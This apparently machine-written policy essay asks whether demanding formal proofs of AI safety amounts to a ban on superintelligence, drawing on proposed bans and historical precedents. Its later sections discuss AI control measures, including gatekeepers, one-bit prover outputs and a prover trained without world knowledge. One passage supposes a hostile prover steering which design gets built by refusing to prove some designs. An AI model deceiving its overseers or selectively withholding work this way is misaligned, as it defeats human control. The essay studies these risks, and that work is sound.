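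The submarine programme offers a useful model for how to treat a proof. Its inspectors certify a submarine only on evidence that someone else can verify, such as measurements and test results, and they don't accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them. A formal proof would do well by that standard, since anyone with a proof checker can verify it. Supplying such evidence for the proof's assumptions would be much harder.

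Ammann's 2026 thesis considers the regulator, who needs good reason to think that the proof is about the system the company is selling. The company may also want to keep its design secret, so the programme is interested in certificates that outsiders can check without seeing sensitive details. Such certificates would settle whether a company had proved what it claimed, which was the issue in the VIPER case, but the regulator would still have to judge whether the claim was the right one.

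The table applies each reading to a proof whose logic is perfect.

| Reading | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Literal zero | Not met | Nobody can be certain that the proof's assumptions are true of the real world |
| No-finding rule | Met until somebody finds the harm | Without a finding, the developer needs no proof; after one, no proof helps |
| Proof-of-property rule | Met, if the property can be written as a formula | The proof is exactly what the rule asks for, but the list may omit the real danger |
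| Practical elimination | Met for narrow systems, not for general ones | Engineers can list the ways a narrow system could cause the harm and collect evidence about each, but nobody can yet do this for a general AI |

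## Whether demanding proof works as a permanent ban

No general AI could meet the practical-elimination standard today, even with a perfect proof, so demanding proof can look like a disguised ban. Whether it is one depends on who makes the demand and what they ask for. Most people who want to stop *superintelligence* (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work) do not ask for proof.

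### What the campaigners ask for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Max Tegmark leads, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay attacking the statement, reported more than 30,000 signatures that month, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both worked on guaranteed-safe AI. Both conditions depend on what people believe, and nobody has the job of deciding when a consensus exists. A proof might help persuade scientists, but they could also agree because of other evidence, or accept a proof's logic and still doubt its world model.

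Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt, but they don't demand a proof of safety, which they doubt is possible. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, they say that even if people could get a proof, it probably wouldn't be worth what it would take to get it, and that they approve of society taking justified risks. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, whose passengers have no reason to discuss the quality of the seatbelts.

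Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proof in their 2023 paper, writing that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never escapes or invents bioweapons must "never run versions that don't provably obey" those requirements. They want the law to treat AI as it treats medicines, requiring developers to meet agreed safety standards before releasing anything dangerous. They also argue that people who prefer other approaches to safety should explain how those approaches guarantee success. Two years later, the statement from Tegmark's institute set a condition that a developer could in principle meet without proof.

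### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. Members of the British Parliament have also sought a ban (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill combines a ban and a pause, which end in very different ways.

The ban covers superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, defines as AI that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no condition under which the ban would end, and the sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it permanent. A new federal department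 would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that somebody built. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The pause would cover other advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). It would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

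The ban depends on what an AI is able to do, so a proof of safety would not exempt it. A superintelligence behind the island's gatekeeper would still match human abilities and would therefore be illegal. The department would have to destroy the system even if its owner offered a flawless proof that the gatekeeper never lets a bad plan through.

The bill also bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) lists six such traits, the first of which is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. It also quotes the sponsors' press release, in which they said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. By the sponsors' description, then, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading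 companies already use. Reason is a libertarian magazine with little sympathy for either sponsor, but the quoted words are the sponsors' own. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and in November he said that a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI could be a priority in the new Congress.

This part of the bill is a no-finding rule, like the Delaney Clause. Once somebody finds a listed trait in a model, the only remedy the sponsors' summary mentions is to remove the dangerous ability under the department's supervision.

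Sanders had introduced a related bill in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. That law must also expressly end the moratorium, according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The table compares these demands.

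| Demand | What would end the prohibition | What a proof of safety would change |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | It might help to persuade scientists |
| Halt sought by Yudkowsky and Soares | No fixed condition, though 80 years might be enough | Nothing, since they doubt that such a proof is possible |
| Rule proposed by Tegmark and Omohundro | A proof, for each system separately | It would make the system legal |
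| The Act's ban on superintelligence | Only a new law | Nothing |
| The Act's pause on advanced AI | A staffed department with clear rules | Nothing, unless the department's rules asked for proof |
| Data centre bill | A new law that expressly ends the moratorium | Nothing |

Only one of the six demands is for proof, and it comes from two researchers who expected AI to make proofs easy to produce. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the Act was unlikely to pass. President Trump, who would have to sign it, told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

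### The argument that a demand for proof is a ban

If a legislature adopted the rule that Tegmark and Omohundro want, a critic could argue that no general AI would ever pass, because no proof can bring the risk to zero and nobody can write the specification or the world model for a general system. The critic could add that any company that tried would lose its customers to rivals that didn't, and that nobody would have the authority to accept a finished proof unless the law named someone.

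The critic's claim about zero is the easiest to answer, because it holds only for laws that require literally zero risk, and a law can set a higher limit. If the regulator who required a residual risk under one in a million accepted one in 10,000 instead, the specification and the world model could each have about one chance in 2,000 of being wrong. That is within the range Littlewood and Rushby consider credible for a very simple component, so a simple system might pass. Although Tegmark and Omohundro write about guarantees, they also want proofs that undesirable outcomes have "probabilities below specified limits".

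Nobody can specify or model a general AI well enough to pass, but narrow systems such as the island's grid controller or a hospital's verified pump can, so the rule isn't a ban on the technology. For a company whose only product is a general model, it is a ban for as long as nobody can produce the specification and the world model. Theorems showing that no verifier can work on every program don't show whether that ban would be permanent.

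Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the line between narrow and general AI would hold. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls "tool AI", meaning AI that only answers questions, an unstable proposal. It argues that as soon as somebody releases a tool, somebody else will turn it into an agent by writing a few lines of code that repeatedly prompt it for the best action and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. This argument applies to any tool that will discuss any subject, but not to the grid controller, which can only be asked about gas. A legislature that wanted to exempt narrow systems would therefore have to define them by the range of their inputs and outputs, not by whether their makers call them tools.

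### Cheaper rivals

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verified software is uncompetitive. He doubts that explicitly written software, which a proof usually requires, will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He says people should use verified software where it is good enough, but that the danger lies in the tasks that only unverified software does well.

Tegmark and Omohundro disagree with Hatfield-Dodds about performance. They expect the ordinary code extracted from a network to run just as fast, so a verified copy would perform as well as the original. But the best evidence in Tegmark's talk was the program that adds numbers. Nobody has extracted ordinary code that writes a legal brief as well as a language model does, so for now Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument. A gatekeeper avoids the problem by leaving the network as it is, but the system is then less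 useful because the gatekeeper refuses some plans.

Suppose two companies sell electricity on the island, each with its own gas plant, wind farm and battery. One has a gatekeeper, which makes it run its plant at 45 MW. The other has no proof and runs its plant at 30 MW, the first plan its AI suggests. The company with the gatekeeper burns 50% more gas, so it has to charge more, and its customers leave. In most hours the wind does not drop and the company without a proof has no trouble, so the customers have no reason to come back. If the law requires both companies to have a gatekeeper, both run their plants at 45 MW and neither loses customers. Everyone then pays a little more for electricity to keep the battery's reserve.

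That answer works on an island with one government, but a rival abroad is harder to bind. The Mindplex essay argues that a Western ban would move research to China, rogue states and criminals. It notes that companies carried on as before after a 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause. Its author also believes that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, so he would oppose a ban even if it worked. Casar said that some people in the technology industry had objected more narrowly, to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

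In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because it would be killing its own people along with everyone else. They think their opponents imagine a bet with a 95% chance of wealth and a 5% chance of extinction, which a reckless leader might take. They accept that some leaders may see the odds that way, so they want monitoring and, as a last resort, military force.

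In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, explains how monitoring could work. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines from one company in the Netherlands. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. But Miotti expects better algorithms and smaller hardware to make such monitoring impossible, perhaps within a few years. For example, if better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²² in ten years, and a rule that applied only above 10²⁵ would no longer cover it.

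So rules can bind all rivals only while the chips remain scarce or if governments cooperate closely. Neither condition depends on whether the rule demands a proof, a charter or a total ban. Cheaper rivals make any costly safety rule fragile, including a proof requirement to the extent that proofs are expensive.

A law can easily supply the missing certifier by naming an agency, as the American law on medicines names the FDA, or by creating a department, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. With Tegmark and Omohundro's compliant chips, officials would not have to decide each case, but people would still have to agree on the specification.

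### Four rules that demanded a showing first

Governments have often forbidden something until somebody shows that a condition has been met. Four American examples ended very differently.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress required drug companies to show that new medicines worked, using "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. The companies complained about the cost, and fewer new medicines reached the market in the following years, but companies have met the requirement thousands of times. The FDA also applied the test to older medicines it had approved for safety alone. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with the rest undecided.

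In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and two related kinds of coronavirus more dangerous or easier to spread, while it worked out how to judge such research. The pause ended in December 2017, although nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, when the health department adopted a procedure in which a panel weighs the risks and benefits of each proposal. In May 2025 a presidential order again stopped funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials wrote a new policy.

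Wisconsin's "Prove It First" law of 1998 applied to mines in sulphide ore, which can leak acid into streams and groundwater for decades. To get a permit, a company had to point to a similar mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for at least ten years without such pollution, and one that had been closed for at least ten years without it. The law became known as the mining moratorium, and no company opened a metal mine in the state before the legislature repealed it in 2017. No new metal mine had opened by 2025 either, so the law may not have been the only obstacle.

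A 1976 California law bars new nuclear power stations until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that its purpose was economic. The law exempted reactors already under construction, and two of them, at Diablo Canyon, started up in the 1980s. The commission had not made the finding by 2025.

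| Rule | Condition | Who could meet it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, 1962 | Controlled studies show that the medicine works | The company applying | Met thousands of times |
| Virus research, 2014 | The government adopts a way to review proposals | The government | Met in 2017, with a new pause in 2025 |
| Wisconsin mines, 1998 | Other mines have stayed clean for ten years, both open and closed | Other mining companies, over decades | Repealed in 2017 |
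| California reactors, 1976 | There is an approved, demonstrated way to dispose of waste | The federal government | Still in force in 2025 |

All four rules named a certifier, so naming one was not enough to ensure that a condition was met. People met only the conditions they could satisfy through their own work, using an existing method. Controlled trials were already established by 1962, and a company could run one in a few years. Officials took three years to write a review procedure. By contrast, a mining company in Wisconsin could not make someone else's old mine cleaner, and no Californian electricity company could build the national waste store. The threshold also mattered, since Congress asked drug makers for substantial evidence, a standard far short of certainty.

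Four cases can't establish a general rule, and politics affected each of them, but they suggest that the effect of demanding proof depends on what has to be proved. A developer who has to prove that its AI never writes outside its own memory is like a drug company, because it has a known method, can do the work itself and will know when it has finished. A developer who has to prove that its AI will cause no catastrophe is closer to a Californian electricity company. It would need a world model covering biology, politics and human behaviour, which no single company could build and nobody knows how to check.

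The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause on advanced AI resembles the pause on virus research, because ending it depends on officials doing something they know how to do. So they can end it, but they could also choose not to. A president who disliked AI or the new department could leave the department short of staff, and the pause would then last until Congress changed the law.

### If proofs become almost free

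Proofs have become much easier to produce since Tegmark and Omohundro wrote their paper in 2023. In it, they divided the making of a verified program into four jobs: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two the hard ones and wanted people to keep control of the specification.

AI took 11 days to write the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits mentions. The people who proved the seL4 kernel correct each wrote about 18,000 lines of proof a year, so a proof that long would take them more than 700 person-years. The comparison is rough, because proving a theorem about numbers differs from proving an operating system correct, and AI may write longer proofs than people would. Still, finding proofs no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

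How much AI provers shorten a project depends on how much of its time would have gone to proof search. Suppose a team needs one year to specify a safe grid controller, two years to build and test the world model and seven years to write the proof. If AI cuts the proof time to almost nothing, the project takes about three years instead of ten. Better provers can't shorten it further unless the other work speeds up too. For the grid, the time saved may be enough to turn a rule that no company could practically meet into one that companies routinely satisfy.

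For a general AI, we have no figures to replace the one year and the two years, because nobody knows how to finish either job. That would be true even if proofs took no effort, because nobody has a statement of "this AI is safe" that is nearly as clear as a mathematical theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, can be stated in one line: no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians had agreed on what they wanted to prove for more than 350 years before they proved it.

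Cheaper proofs weaken the ban only where the demand was never much of a ban, and leave it unchanged for general AI. They do change the politics, because a company can no longer use the excuse that proving some limited property would take ten years. ARIA made a similar judgement when its programme turned from grids to tools for AI-written proofs. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about competitiveness also becomes weaker for ordinary software, since a verified program has no disadvantage if it costs no more than an unverified one. The complaint remains as strong for tasks that people can't specify, such as writing a persuasive letter.

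### Needing strong AI to prove that strong AI is safe

The proofs may also require what the law forbids. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a version of this problem. To turn a neural network's knowledge into code that people can verify, an AI might have to explain everything it knows, and they suspect that this takes at least human-level general intelligence. They add that some researchers think it will "already be too late" by then. They hope that a separate AI could examine the network from outside instead, but that AI might have to be just as capable.

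If the law bars strong AI until it is proven safe, and only strong AI can produce the proof, no developer can legally build it. The rule would be a permanent ban even though each part of it looked reasonable. Two things could prevent this.

The AI needed to write safety proofs may already exist. The systems that proved Fermat's theorem are available now and can plainly write very long proofs. If a country adopted the rule tomorrow and exempted existing models, it could use them to write the proofs. It would need a banned AI to meet the rule only if specifying and modelling the world took a more capable AI than the ones already built. That is possible, and would be a better reason for worry than proof search.

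The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could forbid the tool that a safety-minded developer most needs, an AI that writes verified code for better AI systems, with the proofs. The act's first precursor trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Writing such code and proofs is AI research, so a court could well decide that the trait covers this AI. Casar's narrower bill might also forbid it, depending on its wording.

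The other option is to use a prover that knows nothing about the world. Its developers would train it only on formal mathematics, without books, news or conversations, and would only let it receive a formal statement and return a proof, which a small checker would then accept or reject. Such a system might be superhuman at proving theorems and still not know that people exist, which would make it hard for it to want to deceive them.

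People could also limit what the prover can tell them. If nobody reads its proofs and the checker outputs only "accepted" or "rejected", each question yields at most one bit of information, so 1,000 questions yield at most 125 bytes, less than one text message can hold. Even a hostile prover could do little with that except refuse to prove something it could have proved. Refusing gives it some influence. If engineers submit 1,000 designs for a controller and build the only one that gets a proof, the prover has in effect chosen the design. But every design that passes meets the specification, so the prover's choice can do harm only through gaps in the specification or the world model.

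A prover kept ignorant of the world would no longer be wholly ignorant once it had useful work to do, because a statement about the power grid, for example, contains facts about wind, demand and batteries. More importantly, an AI without knowledge of the world can't help people write a specification or a world model, which are the parts that remain difficult. An AI that could help with those would have to know a great deal about people, which would bring back the reasons for distrusting it. The recent achievements in proof also came from general models such as Claude, which learned from ordinary text as well as mathematics, and a prover trained on mathematics alone would have to catch up with them.

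### Those who want the halt

Some people would not object if a demand for proof stopped superintelligence indefinitely. Miotti argues that governments should prohibit it because no technical solution in sight would keep people in control of AI far more capable than themselves. Even if one brilliant scientist found a solution, he adds, nothing would stop another company or country from building a dangerous system without it. Some people in the industry agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, as saying that the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe, and that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future".

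The main argument against banning advances in AI is that waiting also harms people. Daniel Castro, president of a Washington think tank, said in an ITIF statement (2026) that a ban would be "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower the cost of living.

The two sides would have to disagree about how much a delay lowers the risk of extinction, and a rough calculation gives the break-even point. About 60 million people die each year, out of about 8 billion. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, the assumption most favorable to AI, then a one-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths, as many as a 0.75% risk of extinction would cause on average. The delay is worth it if it lowers the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. An 80-year halt would have to lower it by about 60 points. If superintelligence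 would prevent only a tenth of deaths, these thresholds fall to 0.075 and 6 points.

Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, so for them even the least favourable of these figures supports a long halt, provided that people use the time to learn how to do better. Someone who puts the risk at 2% would reject an 80-year halt under any of the figures but might accept a two-year one. The calculation leaves out future generations, who lose everything if humanity dies out, and counting them favours waiting. It also leaves out Miotti's own warning that a ban gets harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. If a halt failed after 20 years, the least careful developer might be the first to build superintelligence.

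Supporters of a halt also have reasons to avoid asking for proof. A dangerous system can satisfy a rule that requires proof of a particular property, and the company would then have a certificate from the people who most wanted to stop it. A demand that looks reasonable may also lose public support once people notice that nobody can meet it, and Wisconsin's legislature eventually repealed a law of that kind. An open prohibition, such as the one in the Act, avoids both problems, although the next Congress could still repeal it.

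Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how anyone would know when the halt should end. They point out that people have managed nuclear weapons for eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war, and suggest that another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough". That is a hope about what research would produce, and it gives a future government no test to apply. The Statement on Superintelligence does include a test, scientific consensus, but scientists disagree about most important questions, so a few determined sceptics might be able to block it for as long as they liked. If supporters want a halt to be temporary, it needs a condition that somebody could recognise as met. Proofs of limited properties could be part of that condition, alongside the other evidence that the nuclear designers use.
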